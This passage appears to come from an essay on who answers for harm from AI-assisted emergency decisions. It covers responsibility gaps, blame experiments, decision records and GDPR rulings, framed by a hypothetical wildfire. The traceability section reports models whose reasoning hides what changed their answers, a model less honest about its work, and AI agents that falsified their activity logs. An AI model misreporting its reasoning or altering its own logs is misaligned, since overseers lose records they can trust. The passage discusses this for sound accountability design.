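Suppose instead that the developer tested the software on care homes, the contractor displayed every warning, the authority held rehearsals and the crews reported promptly. The software still puts the care home last, because of a pattern in its training data that no reasonable test would have revealed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of case a *responsibility gap* in 2004. We usually hold manufacturers responsible for defects and operators responsible for misuse. But Matthias argued that when a machine learns from data, neither may have enough control over its behaviour to be fairly held responsible.

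Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon kills soldiers who are surrendering, its programmers may have warned that it could make unexpected choices, and the officer who sent it could not have predicted this one. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons is wrong because in a just war someone must be able to answer for the deaths.

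Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that an AI can take over the functions of a human role, but that the responsibility moves to other people rather than disappearing. In their view, the most important decision is whether to use an opaque system at all, which someone makes before the system recommends anything, and the default should be not to use it.

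Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a limited supply that fatigue and overload use up. Their example is a military commander who can handle the present threat but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front. She should consider an opaque system only if carrying on without it would exhaust the judgement she needs for later decisions, and if no colleague or more predictable system could take over some of the work. Even then, she can limit the system to certain tasks, such as handling incoming missiles and drones.

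This gives us something definite to blame people for. A commander who switches on an opaque system out of laziness answers for that choice, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular error that followed. But exhausted people may misjudge how exhausted they are. Wood and Rebera argue that superiors should take the decision away from anyone unfit to make it, which makes the superiors responsible for noticing who is unfit. They also think that someone who delegates should end the day with almost no capacity for judgement left, since having more left would mean they had delegated too much. That is an odd standard for a fire commander, who needs to keep some capacity in reserve in case the wind changes.

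In the wildfire, the commander may never have chosen to rely on the software, because the fire authority bought it and wrote it into the town's procedures. The authority then has to answer for relying on it, which is different from being to blame for the deaths. Aviation regulators faced the same situation with TCAS, since nobody could predict which few flights it would endanger. A regulator can owe the families of passengers on those flights an explanation, and have a good one, without having done anything wrong.

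I think this reply refutes the claim that nobody has to answer for an unforeseeable error. It doesn't refute Matthias or Sparrow on blame, because carefully choosing to rely on a good system isn't a fault. Sparrow could say that an explanation is not enough when the machine has killed people, and that the choice to rely on it was therefore wrong from the start.

### Too many people to blame

More often, people did have control and knowledge, but each had only a little. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the *problem of many hands* in 1980, when writing about public officials. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, describes how the problem works with AI. The designers say they built only an early framework, the data scientists say they only picked the best metrics, and the testers say the system met its requirements.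 The managers say they relied on expert advice, the operators say the system acted by itself, and all five groups can be telling the truth.

This problem predates AI. Longo cites a 2019 analysis by Merel Ekelhof, which found that even without autonomous systems, military targeting splits control among so many people that no one has full control at any stage.

The problem is also less severe if blame can add up to more than 100%. The Shapley value divides a fixed total between contributors, so one person's share shrinks as another's grows, but moral blame doesn't have to work that way. If the contractor and the crew leader could each have saved four lives with a single message, neither is half as guilty because the other also kept quiet. Maximilian Kiener argued in 2024 that AI therefore tends to make many people responsible instead of leaving a responsibility gap, and that the difficulty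 is dealing with so many of them.

That still leaves cases in which 20 people each made a tiny mistake and none deserves more than a reprimand. One option is to hold the organisation itself responsible. Devitt does this but acknowledges the objection that an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame. This may matter less to the families in the valley than to philosophers, because a fire authority can explain what happened, pay compensation and change its procedures whether or not it feels anything.

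### Gaps in blame, explanation and prevention

Talk of a single responsibility gap can hide the fact that different things are missing. Longo uses a typology that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci published in 2021, which distinguishes four gaps:

- *Culpability*: nobody can fairly take the blame for the harm.
- *Moral accountability*: the people involved cannot explain to others why they made the decision.
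- *Public accountability*: citizens get no explanation from public officials or institutions.
- *Active responsibility*: nobody was aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm in the first place.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. If the town dismisses the commander, it has found someone to blame, but the commander still cannot explain why the software put the care home last. The public may learn nothing if the contract keeps the software's workings secret. Unless someone has the job of timing the loading every spring, the same thing can happen again. An authority could also publish everything and fix the procedure without finding anyone who deserved to lose their job. The public lacks an explanation for the Minab strike, whether or not anyone turns out to be culpable.

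To close these gaps, Longo suggests an illustrative table that gives each role its own duties. Interface engineers must display uncertainty faithfully. Operators monitor the system and decide when to override it. The mission commander sets the objectives, decides how much risk is acceptable and authorises deployment. The organisation is responsible for training, procedures and evaluation. In the wildfire example, the care home's loading time involves uncertainty, monitoring, acceptable risk and procedure, so it relates to the duties of all four roles, but the table doesn't require any of them to check it. A town would have to list specific tasks in its table, such as "the station officer times the care home's loading each March". It would also have to treat an override as a strategic act, because an operator who overrides a plan has chosen a different course of action.

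### What makes human control meaningful

The most influential attempt to prevent responsibility gaps is *meaningful human control*. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and notes that it still has no generally accepted definition. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave it a philosophical basis, starting from Fischer and Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and that they accept as their own.

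Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for a whole system of people and machines. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of humans and to the relevant facts. *Tracing* requires at least one person who designed or uses the system to properly understand what it can do and their own moral role in its effects.

A practical way to test for tracking is to change a fact that people care about and see whether the plan changes. If the software gives the same plan for a town with 40 care-home residents as for a town with none, it isn't tracking the reason for giving them priority. Software that ranks plans by the average time to safety would probably fail this test. The town can run the test a year before any fire, without inspecting the software's inner workings.

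The tracing condition is hard to satisfy just by naming someone on a form. A commander with two hours of training doesn't understand the software's limits. The contractor does, but may see the job as purely technical and accept no moral role in it. A town could meet the condition by training the commander better or by giving a named engineer the authority to withdraw the system. Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, and a system with an approval button could still fail both. A standing order that sends everyone to the school if the bridge closes could meet both.

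One objection to the tracking condition is that people's reasons conflict, and it doesn't specify whose should win. The care home's manager, the commander and a father of three on the next street may want different priorities. People may also feel no control over a system that follows their own reasons. van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, observed this among seven health professionals in a simulated pandemic with too few hospital beds. The professionals first sorted 16 patients alone, then 16 more with advice from an AI agent. Next, they answered a questionnaire on whether age, profession, gender or family should affect a patient's priority. One agent used their answers to divide the patients between itself and them, and another used the answers to decide every case by itself.

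None of the seven professionals felt that the questionnaire gave them control. On a five-point scale, their agreement that they felt responsible for the patients averaged 4.58 when the agent gave advice and 4.16 when it shared the work, and was lowest when it decided alone. The sample was tiny, and tiredness may have affected the results because the autonomous agent always came last. The professionals still had some reason to feel uneasy. When two patients had equal scores and only one bed was left, the autonomous agent gave it to whichever patient came first, a rule the questionnaire did not mention.

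### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for situations in which the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame and the technology's reputation survives. The metaphor comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. It applies only when the human had little control, so it would not cover a commander who watched television for eight minutes instead of phoning the care home, because that commander would deserve the blame.

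Longo cites four conditions that a supervisor must meet for oversight to be effective: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. An approval button provides only the first, and only if there is time to use it. In the triage simulation, for example, participants tended to take the agent's advice as what doctors in general would decide. "All those other doctors probably know best," one of them said. But the advice came from the answers of ten people with no medical expertise. If a patient had died because of it, it would have been easy to blame the professional, who was the only qualified person involved.

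Armies tend to blame the killing of civilians on a few "bad apples", who meant to do it, or "mad" ones, who lost their judgement. Devitt adds "cooked" apples, good soldiers whose superiors put them in an impossible position, for example by surrounding them with systems that push them to comply with an algorithm. Devitt predicts that society will punish these operators after an incident, while the people who build, deploy and maintain the systems face little accountability. Psychologists and economists have tested parts of this prediction.

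### Paying to punish

People give up nothing when they say whom they blame, so their answers are weak evidence. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, instead let people pay to punish others. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. Player A could divide 20 points fairly, with five for everyone, or unfairly, with nine each for A and B and one each for two receivers. A could also delegate the decision to B, who then had to make it. A randomly chosen receiver could spend one point to take away up to seven from the others.

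In one variation, A could delegate only to a computerised die, which picked the unfair split 40% of the time. In the other, A could not choose the unfair split personally. The table gives the average number of points receivers took away after an unfair split.

| How the unfair split came about | Taken from A | Taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
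| A delegated and the die picked it | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| A could only be fair or delegate, and B chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Delegating to B reduced A's punishment by 69%, and more As delegated when receivers could punish (56%) than when they could not (17%). Delegating was also the most profitable choice, earning A 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for being fair and 4.73 for being unfair. Over ten rounds, receivers continued to punish mainly B, while the share of As who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second.

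A moral philosopher would recommend some of this, since B had full control, understood the consequences and could have chosen the fair split. But A gave up the chance to guarantee fairness. Receivers seem to have blamed A for this to some extent, since they took more from an A who had delegated than from a B who had no say.

Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern by measuring each player's responsibility as how much their action raised the probability of the unfair split. In the main experiment, 39% of groups ended up with that split. A's delegation raised the probability to 40%, and B's choice of the unfair split raised it to 100%. If receivers had known these figures, A's share of the responsibility would have been only about 2%, but A received a quarter of the two players' punishment. The measure depends on what receivers believed, which may have differed from these figures. It still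 predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal payoffs or bad intentions.

By this measure, the wildfire commander would take almost no blame for relying on software that people think is about as good as the average commander. The commander's share of the blame would grow only if people thought the software was worse. However, the experiment involved no AI, and software is neither a person who can lose points nor a die. The commander would escape about a third of the punishment if observers saw the software as a die, judging by the die variation, and might escape more than two thirds if they saw it as a person. But observers cannot fine a program, so they might blame the commander after all, or the company behind the software. The players were also greedy, whereas a commander who picks the wrong road has usually made an honest mistake.

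The moral conditions and actual punishment conflict more clearly when the intermediary is powerless. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) reports an experiment in which the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. When the first player delegated the choice, receivers punished the intermediary more, and the first player less, than when the first player chose directly. This did not happen when the intermediary could only trigger a random choice. A commander whose screen offers two plans that both abandon the care home is in a similar position, and attracts blame for choosing between them even though neither avoids the harm.

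Shifting blame can also backfire. In *Shifting Blame?* (2017), Garofalo and Rott studied decision-makers who had a spokesperson announce their decision. When the decision was unfair and there was room to shift blame, receivers punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily. Spokespersons tended to express regret, whereas decision-makers gave reasons, and receivers seem to have taken this as an attempt to avoid blame. A fire authority might get the same reaction if it sent its software supplier to speak to the press about a bad outcome.

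### How responsible do people feel?

People who don't feel responsible for a decision may put less effort into getting it right. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) examined how giving or taking orders affects this feeling. They recruited 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent pressed a key that either gave the victim a painful electric shock or did not, and each shock earned five cents. The agent chose freely while the commander watched in one condition, and had to obey the commander's decision in the other.

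Each key press also produced a tone after a short delay, and participants estimated the delay. People usually judge the delay to be shorter when they act voluntarily, so researchers use these estimates as an indirect measure of the *sense of agency*, the feeling of being the author of an action. Afterwards, participants rated how responsible they had felt.

| Role | Estimated delay | Felt responsibility |
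|---|---|---|
| Agent choosing freely | 437 ms | 89% |
| Agent under orders | 487 ms | 41% |
| Commander giving orders | 477 ms | 81.5% |

Commanders said they felt responsible, but their time estimates resembled those of people who lacked agency. Their estimates were almost the same when they merely watched (475 ms). Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders know they ought to feel responsible and answer accordingly. They also offer a simpler explanation. Commanders spoke while agents pressed a key, and the measure may partly reflect moving one's own hand.

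It is also unclear whether a weaker sense of agency makes commanders more willing to cause harm. In this experiment, participants ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they gave as free agents (31.6 out of 60, compared with 29.2). In a second experiment, 33 women ordered fewer shocks as commanders than they gave as free agents (31.3, compared with 36.3). The lower sense of agency under orders is a more consistent finding. *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action*, a later study, found it again when participants never swapped places with the victim.

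Many people in a chain of command neither make the decision nor carry it out. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, had the same people decide on shocks in some rounds and pass on the experimenter's orders in others. Their time estimates, used as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, did not differ between the two roles, or between commanders whose orders were carried out by a human and those whose orders were carried out by a robot. Participants never delivered the shocks themselves, so the study doesn't show that relaying an order reduces the sense of agency. Brain scans showed that activity in regions linked to empathy was equally low in both roles, and lower than in people from an earlier study who had delivered the shocks directly.

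The robot was a simple device that always obeyed, so these results may not apply to AI agents that choose their own steps. However, the results do not suggest that commanders will feel more like the author of an action when no other human shares it.

### Judging professionals who overrule an AI

Two studies of mock jurors examined situations closer to the commander's. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) had about 2,000 American adults judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, jurors judged doctors more favourably if they had accepted it. When it recommended an unusual dose, doctors who rejected it and gave the standard dose got no comparable benefit.

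In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave mock jurors a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. Jurors sided with the patient more often if an AI had spotted the problem than if it had missed it too. They blamed the radiologist less when they were told how often the AI made mistakes. The scan was the same in every version, so the AI's answer affected the verdict without changing what the radiologist could see. This difference is partly reasonable, since a warning gives a doctor a reason to look again. But if a system raises many false alarms, doctors will have been right to ignore many of its warnings, and a juror hears only about the one that was correct.

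The surgical resident in the trauma experiment therefore had some reason to fear going against the machine. But these studies used short written cases, while real jurors hear experts and deliberate together. The studies also concern medicine, where there is often a standard treatment for comparison, and a wildfire commander may have no such standard.

### What blame does to the people who choose and act

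Under the moral conditions, responsibility falls mostly on those who had time and knowledge, such as the fire authority and the contractor. In practice, people tend to punish whoever made the last visible choice. The managers at the Israeli dairy likewise held an operator fully responsible for obeying a false alert.

How people assign blame affects which option a commander chooses. Suppose River Road carries a 30% risk of deaths and Ridge Road 20%, and the software recommends River Road. If deaths occur, the commander receives four units of blame for having followed the software or ten for having overruled it. The expected blame is then 1.2 units for River Road and 2 for Ridge Road. A commander who wants only to avoid blame will therefore take the more dangerous road, and will look careful. If the blame were equal in both cases, the safer road would also bring the commander less expected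 blame.

The people who carry out the plan have different reasons to keep quiet. Knowledge is one of the conditions for blame, and a crew leader who times the loading now knows that it takes 25 minutes. Under a rule that punishes only people who knew, the crew leader is safest not timing it at all. Devitt's exception for people who keep themselves ignorant is meant to prevent this, but it is hard to prove that someone chose not to find out. Crews may also ask for exact orders and refuse any discretion, because they can be blamed even for choosing between two bad options. The commander would then lose the local knowledge that makes crews worth consulting.

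Organisations and suppliers benefit from keeping a human approver, even if that person cannot check anything. Longo cites Ben Green's 2022 argument that rules requiring human oversight can encourage rubber-stamping and shift responsibility from institutions to frontline staff. If an approver's signature is enough to shift the blame, the fire authority has less reason to pay for a rehearsal.

Some of these incentives are easy to change. The town could promise not to discipline anyone for reporting a problem or refusing an order they honestly believe the crews cannot carry out. It could judge commanders by what they knew at the time, whether they followed the software or overruled it. Longo, drawing on the philosopher Maureen Sie, also suggests that reviews should distinguish between people who were overloaded or lacked the skill, people who knowingly broke a rule, and people who reasonably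 disagreed with it. The crew leader who stayed silent might belong to the first group, in which case extra radio practice would help more than a reprimand.

None of this would remove the pain of having been involved. Longo describes operators who feel remorse even though they broke no rule and nobody holds them responsible. The commander may need support for years after an inquiry clears them, and so may the driver of the minibus behind the one that burned.

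## What has to be recorded to trace a decision?

The inquiry into the care-home deaths could judge the commander, the crew leader and the contractor only because it had found out what each of them saw and did. *Traceability* is the ability to reconstruct later what each person or system contributed to a decision, and on what grounds. An inquiry may try to establish what happened, why the software made its recommendation and why people accepted it, and each question needs different evidence.

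A log, an automatic record of events and their times, is the best evidence of what happened. It can show that the commander approved the plan at minute 12, but not whether they had read it. An explanation from the software should give the inquiry the reason the care home came last, though that reason may be wrong. Only the commander can say why they didn't phone the care home, and by the time of the inquiry they may have forgotten or may want to protect themselves.

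### Texts from the Eaton fire

A dispute over the Eaton fire shows how far an inquiry can get with statements and partial records. On the night of 7 January 2025, as the fire burned around Altadena, near Los Angeles, human commanders were deciding whom to evacuate. Field staff later recalled suggesting, shortly before midnight, that evacuation orders cover the foothills from Altadena west to La Cañada. According to McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), staff at Unified Command, which was running the response, did not recall this suggestion.

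A later investigation found texts that field staff had sent at 11:30 and 11:32 p.m., after phoning Unified Command at 11:23. The texts named two zones that were already under evacuation orders, and mentioned neither Altadena nor La Cañada. McChrystal Group concludes only that the texts do not confirm the wider suggestion. The County of Los Angeles Fire Department (2026) says a text confirmed that the conversation was about Sierra Madre, a different community. A recording of the call would have shown everything people said, but a text sent seven minutes later does not, so the more cautious reading seems better supported.

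Los Angeles County's *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026) reproduces screenshots and pictures of staff phones, which suggests that the evidence was scattered. The county also found that conflicting and outdated policies on who could order an evacuation had led to a lack of clear documentation. A form that asks for the decision-maker's name helps little if two agencies each think the other one decides.

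Los Angeles County's timeline also shows why an order and its execution need separate times. At about 3:00 a.m., Incident Command directed staff to send new evacuation messages, which went out at 3:25. A record with only the second time would not show the roughly 25-minute delay.

### A record for the wildfire

The handover from the strategic to the operational role is a good time to make the record, because the commander's reasons and doubts can easily get lost then. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a decision record for AI laboratories and for organisations that use their systems. It states who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. For a time-critical decision, the record should also state how old the information was and how long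 the person had to decide.

For the fire in which four care-home residents died, the record might look like this:

| Entry | What the record holds |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their age | Fire position, 3 minutes old; wind, 1 minute old; care-home loading time of 10 minutes, a factory setting that nobody had measured in this town |
| Software version | Version 4.2, with display settings that the contractor changed in May |
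| Options shown | River Road, Ridge Road, school |
| Options filtered out | Ridge Road for 860 people and the school for 40, because the settings treat the town as one unit |
| Recommendation and uncertainty | River Road, care home last; everyone out 55 minutes after the order, give or take 4, counting uncertainty about traffic only |
| What the screen showed | The plan and 30 estimates, without the manual's warning about people who cannot walk to a car |
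| Who chose | The duty commander, by name |
| Time available | Recommendation at minute 2, approval at minute 12, last time to decide at minute 20 |
| Objections | None received |
| Order given | "River Road, care home last", sent at minute 12; all five crew leaders had acknowledged it by minute 15 |
| What was done | Loading began at minute 45 and ended at minute 70 instead of 55; the fire caught the last minibus at minute 78 |

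This would let an inquiry do a calculation that nobody did on the night. The plan was due to finish at minute 67, eight minutes before the fire reached the first houses, so an error of more than eight minutes in the loading estimate could kill people. The estimate was wrong by 15 minutes.

The entry for what the screen showed is easy to leave out because engineers tend to log what the software calculated, but the commander saw only what was on the contractor's display. The entry for filtered options also matters, because a commander cannot explain why a plan they never saw was rejected.

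If the entry for objections is "None received", the crew leader may have had no doubts or may have had doubts and kept quiet, so the inquiry has to ask which it was.

Even roles that sound obvious are hard to reconstruct later. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 86 papers on people working with AI and found that only 20 specified who could see the AI's output. When two trained coders independently classified the kind of authority people held, they agreed on only 5 of 15 papers. A town should expect notes made during a fire to be even less clear, because the people writing them have less time than researchers do to describe who did what.

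### A disaster-warning pilot that logged its advice

*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes a municipal pilot of Climate RADAR, which uses a language model to turn flood and heatwave warnings into specific advice for residents, volunteers and officials. In interviews, municipal staff asked who would be responsible if a recommendation was wrong. The pilot logged every recommendation with the time, the model version and the data sources, and Lim reports that this raised staff's trust to an average of 4.4 out of 5.

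The evidence for that is weak. Lim doesn't report how many staff gave ratings, what they answered before, or how they would have rated the same system without a log. In the paper's table of overall results, nearly the same figure, 4.41, is the trust rating for the whole system, compared with 3.38 for the older way of working. The paper labels those results as coming from 52 user-study participants. The system also gave people clearer advice and lowered their mental workload, so the log may have contributed little to the difference.

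Measuring trust also doesn't show whether the log works. A direct test would be to give an investigator a bad recommendation from the pilot and ask them to find the cause, but nobody did this. A log that makes staff trust the system more could even do harm if they check its advice less because they assume somebody else will read the log.

Some of the design is still worth copying. An operator has to confirm a citywide siren or the opening of a shelter, and the system stores the reasons together with the evidence. It also keeps a version history of its thresholds and message templates, with a justification for each change. If the wildfire town had done the same for its display settings, the contractor would have had to write down a reason for removing the warning.

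### Splitting a decision into levels

A decision is easier to trace if the system makes it in steps and saves the result of each one. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with five levels. The levels assess whether a social media post is informative about a disaster, what kind of humanitarian effort a post concerns, and how bad the damage looks in a post, a satellite image and a drone image. At each level, one model gives every possible answer a confidence score. A second program, which learned by trial and error, then picks an answer or requests another example.

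This shows where a system is weak. The satellite model found 99% of the images with major damage, while the drone model found only 47% of those with destroyed buildings. A single score for the whole system would have hidden the difference. In the wildfire, separate levels for the fire's arrival, the loading times and the ranking of plans would have quickly led the inquiry to the ten-minute estimate. But levels don't show what happens inside each one, so they wouldn't explain why the drone model missed more than half of the images with destroyed buildings.

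Dcruz and colleagues also compared the system with 61 people who had experienced disasters as victims, volunteers or stakeholders in relief work. The system was right 88% of the time, and the people were right 63% of the time. The gap is about 25 percentage points, which the paper's headline figure expresses as a relative increase in accuracy of 38.93%.

It is doubtful that the levels caused this gap. The people worked through the same five levels, but without the confidence scores. A program that always picked the answer with the highest score was right 82% of the time, so the scores account for about 19 of the 25 points. The reported results are also inconsistent. The paper gives the system's average as 1.4 points, but it also reports that the system earned the maximum of 5 points in 1,736 of 1,809 runs, which would make the average at least 4.6 even if every other run had scored the minimum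 of −5.

Each level also drew its example at random, so the satellite image could show a different disaster from the post, and the five levels were not really parts of one decision. All the tasks involved labelling posts and pictures, and nobody tried to trace an error afterwards. The experiment is some evidence that a program can label disaster images better than people can, but the claim that levels help investigators rests on common sense so far.

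### Why did the software recommend it?

If the planner runs on a language model, its later explanation of why the care home came last may not match the process that produced the recommendation. The model generates that explanation as new text when the inquiry asks for it, so the explanation can be fluent and still be wrong.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In the other cases, the reasoning gave different grounds for an answer the model would not have chosen without the hint. Both models are now old, but the test shows that a detailed and sensible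 account can omit the factor that changed the answer.

Newer models' accounts of their own work still need checking, since 2026 results showed that the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest about its work than its predecessor. A model's stated confidence can also mislead. When Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify their 86 papers from titles, abstracts and similar details, it was highly confident about roughly half of them. Only 55% of those confident answers in one run and 52% in another matched the labels people assigned after reading the full papers. Its medium-confidence answers matched more often.

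An agent may also be able to change its own log of its actions. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI in 2026 falsified their activity logs, and recommend that the system watching an agent write the record, never the agent itself. In the wildfire, the traffic lights and the phone network can each log the commands they receive.

The software's explanation still belongs in the record. If the commander read it before approving the plan, it is evidence of why they accepted the plan, even if it doesn't show why the software proposed it. The inquiry can also test the explanation.

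### Running the decision again

An inquiry can often rerun the software if it has the saved inputs, the settings and the same version of the model. A town whose supplier hosts the model should therefore have a contract that keeps old versions available. ACAS X, which looks up its advice in stored tables, should give the same advice each time for the same estimated situation. A language model may not, because it usually picks its words partly at random. If 95 of 100 reruns recommend River Road, that was the system's normal answer. If only five do, the town acted on an unusual answer, and the inquiry should ask why anyone relied on a single run.

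Changing the inputs reveals more, as it did in the experiment with hints. The inquiry can rerun the software with the loading time raised from 10 minutes to 25, changing nothing else. If the software now puts the care home first, the bad estimate caused it to be placed last. If the care home still comes last, the cause may be a scoring rule that ranks plans by average time to safety.

An inquiry that changes one factor at a time can miss causes that are each enough to produce the outcome. Suppose either the short estimate or the scoring rule is enough to put the care home last. Correcting only one of them then leaves the care home last, so an inquiry that stopped there would clear both. It has to correct both together to see the care home move up the list.

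Reruns cannot show that a recommendation was right. Shi and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 twice each on their papers. All four runs agreed on whether 53 of the papers belonged in the core evidence or in some other category, but 17 of those unanimous answers (32%) differed from the labels based on the full text. None of the runs had access to the full text, so their agreement could not make up for the missing information. Similarly, a hundred reruns that all use the ten-minute loading time cannot show whether that time is correct.

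The commander now knows how the night ended, so he or she can't repeat the decision under the same conditions. But the inquiry could show the saved screen to 20 other commanders, give each the same ten minutes, and count how many phone the care home. If only two do, most trained people would have missed the error too, and the display deserves more of the inquiry's attention than the commander does.

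### A log that nobody can act on

Even a perfect record may change nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a record alone provides *answerability*, the half of accountability that concerns explaining a decision, but not the consequences. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that a trace can support accountability when it reaches people across a line of authority and someone can question, correct or justify the action.

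After the Eaton fire, a group of residents and local organisations asked California's attorney general to "compel testimony, examine withheld data and records", CALÓ News reports. Their difficulty was getting records and making officials answer questions about them. The fire department later released an investigation by an outside firm, which found that Unified Command had acted appropriately. But the department had initiated that investigation, so residents who distrust the department have a reason to want one initiated by someone else.

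This objection is correct, and a legal duty to keep logs doesn't answer it unless someone outside the organisation can use them. But it is a reason to add powers to the log rather than do without one, because an inquiry that can dismiss people but has no records can only compare people's memories. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an independent supervisor should read the full record, while the public should be told that the record exists, who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The fire authority could then keep sensitive details private but couldn't hide the whole record.

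### Watching the crew

Logs can also become a way to monitor junior staff, because automatic recording covers whoever uses a screen or a radio during the emergency. In the wildfire, the log would show to the second how long the crew leader stayed silent, but not that the fire authority had failed to rehearse, since a rehearsal that never took place leaves no entry. A manager who reads only the log could turn the crew leader into a moral crumple zone, blamed for the authority's failure as well.

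One remedy is to start the record much earlier. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that releasing an AI model is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and they want the record to include the earlier ones that made the release inevitable. For the town, these include buying the software, changing its display and cancelling a rehearsal. A calendar that shows when each rehearsal is due and names anyone who postpones it would make the authority's inaction as visible as the crew leader's silence.

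Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have the supervisor hold the names of people who challenge a decision, so that junior staff can object without being punished. This should work in a large organisation, but in a town with five crew leaders, everybody will guess who objected to the care-home plan. Small teams therefore depend more on a promise not to punish objections, like Toyota's rule that any worker may stop the production line. The town could also ban the use of logs in performance reviews and delete routine recordings after a few months.

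People who know their decisions are being recorded may choose whatever is easiest to defend, which for a commander will often mean following the software. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this risk and want reviewers to judge, regardless of the outcome, whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings. They concede that this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

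### Paperwork during a fire

The wildfire record has 11 entries. Typing them at 30 seconds each would take the commander five and a half minutes, more than a quarter of the 20 minutes available for the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that surgeons, pilots, auditors and judges all sign for their decisions, and write that "None of them is slower for it." They give no measurements, and three of them disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions. Judges also rarely sign rulings under time pressure like the commander's, with a fire 75 minutes away.

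Keeping the record takes far less work if software fills in most of it. The software already has the inputs, its own version number, the options and the times, and it can save a screenshot. Lim reports that Climate RADAR added negligible computing time but gives no figure, and computing time doesn't measure staff time.

The machines don't record the commander's reasons or other people's doubts. The commander could give the reasons aloud over a radio channel that the town records: "River Road, because Ridge Road is too dry. Nobody has checked the care home." That takes about ten seconds, and a crew leader who hears that the care home hasn't been checked may respond. Others can raise objections on the same channel without filling in a form.

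Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record to exist before anyone acts on the decision. Even in a fire, the automatic entries and the spoken reason can be recorded by then. A fuller account will have to wait, and it will be less reliable, since the paramedics in the high-stress simulation remembered less of their case. The commander should be free to add one the next morning, but it should carry that morning's date to show that the commander already knew four people had died.

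## Where does the law place responsibility?

The record of the wildfire shows that the commander approved the plan at minute 12, but the law doesn't always treat a decision as belonging to the person who approved it. European judges and American regulators have considered machines whose recommendations largely determine the outcome. Their conclusions affect who has to explain a decision and who pays if it goes wrong.

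### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a credit score that one company calculated and another acted on. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its method, but kept the details of the calculation secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

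The Court disagreed. Article 22 applies only when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The Court held that calculating a score meets all three conditions if someone else "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low.

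The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic and the bank generally couldn't, because it didn't have the information. A town and its software supplier could end up in the same position after a fire.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores. A bank that refuses nearly every low-scoring applicant has a human share close to zero in Douer and Meyer's terms. But the Court set no percentage, so nobody knows how often lenders would have to depart from a score before it stopped counting as the decision. The supplier's legal position therefore depends partly on how its customers use the scores.

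Automated decisions under Article 22 are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The choice of River Road probably falls outside the article, because it doesn't rest on personal facts about each resident. A triage score that hospital staff nearly always follow would be closer to SCHUFA's score. It would use health data, which the GDPR allows in such decisions only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest laid down in law. An unconscious patient cannot consent, and saving a life is not a separate exception. The hospital would need a specific law allowing it to use the score this way, or doctors who depart from the score in practice.

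In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what people can demand to know about an automated decision. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. But the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

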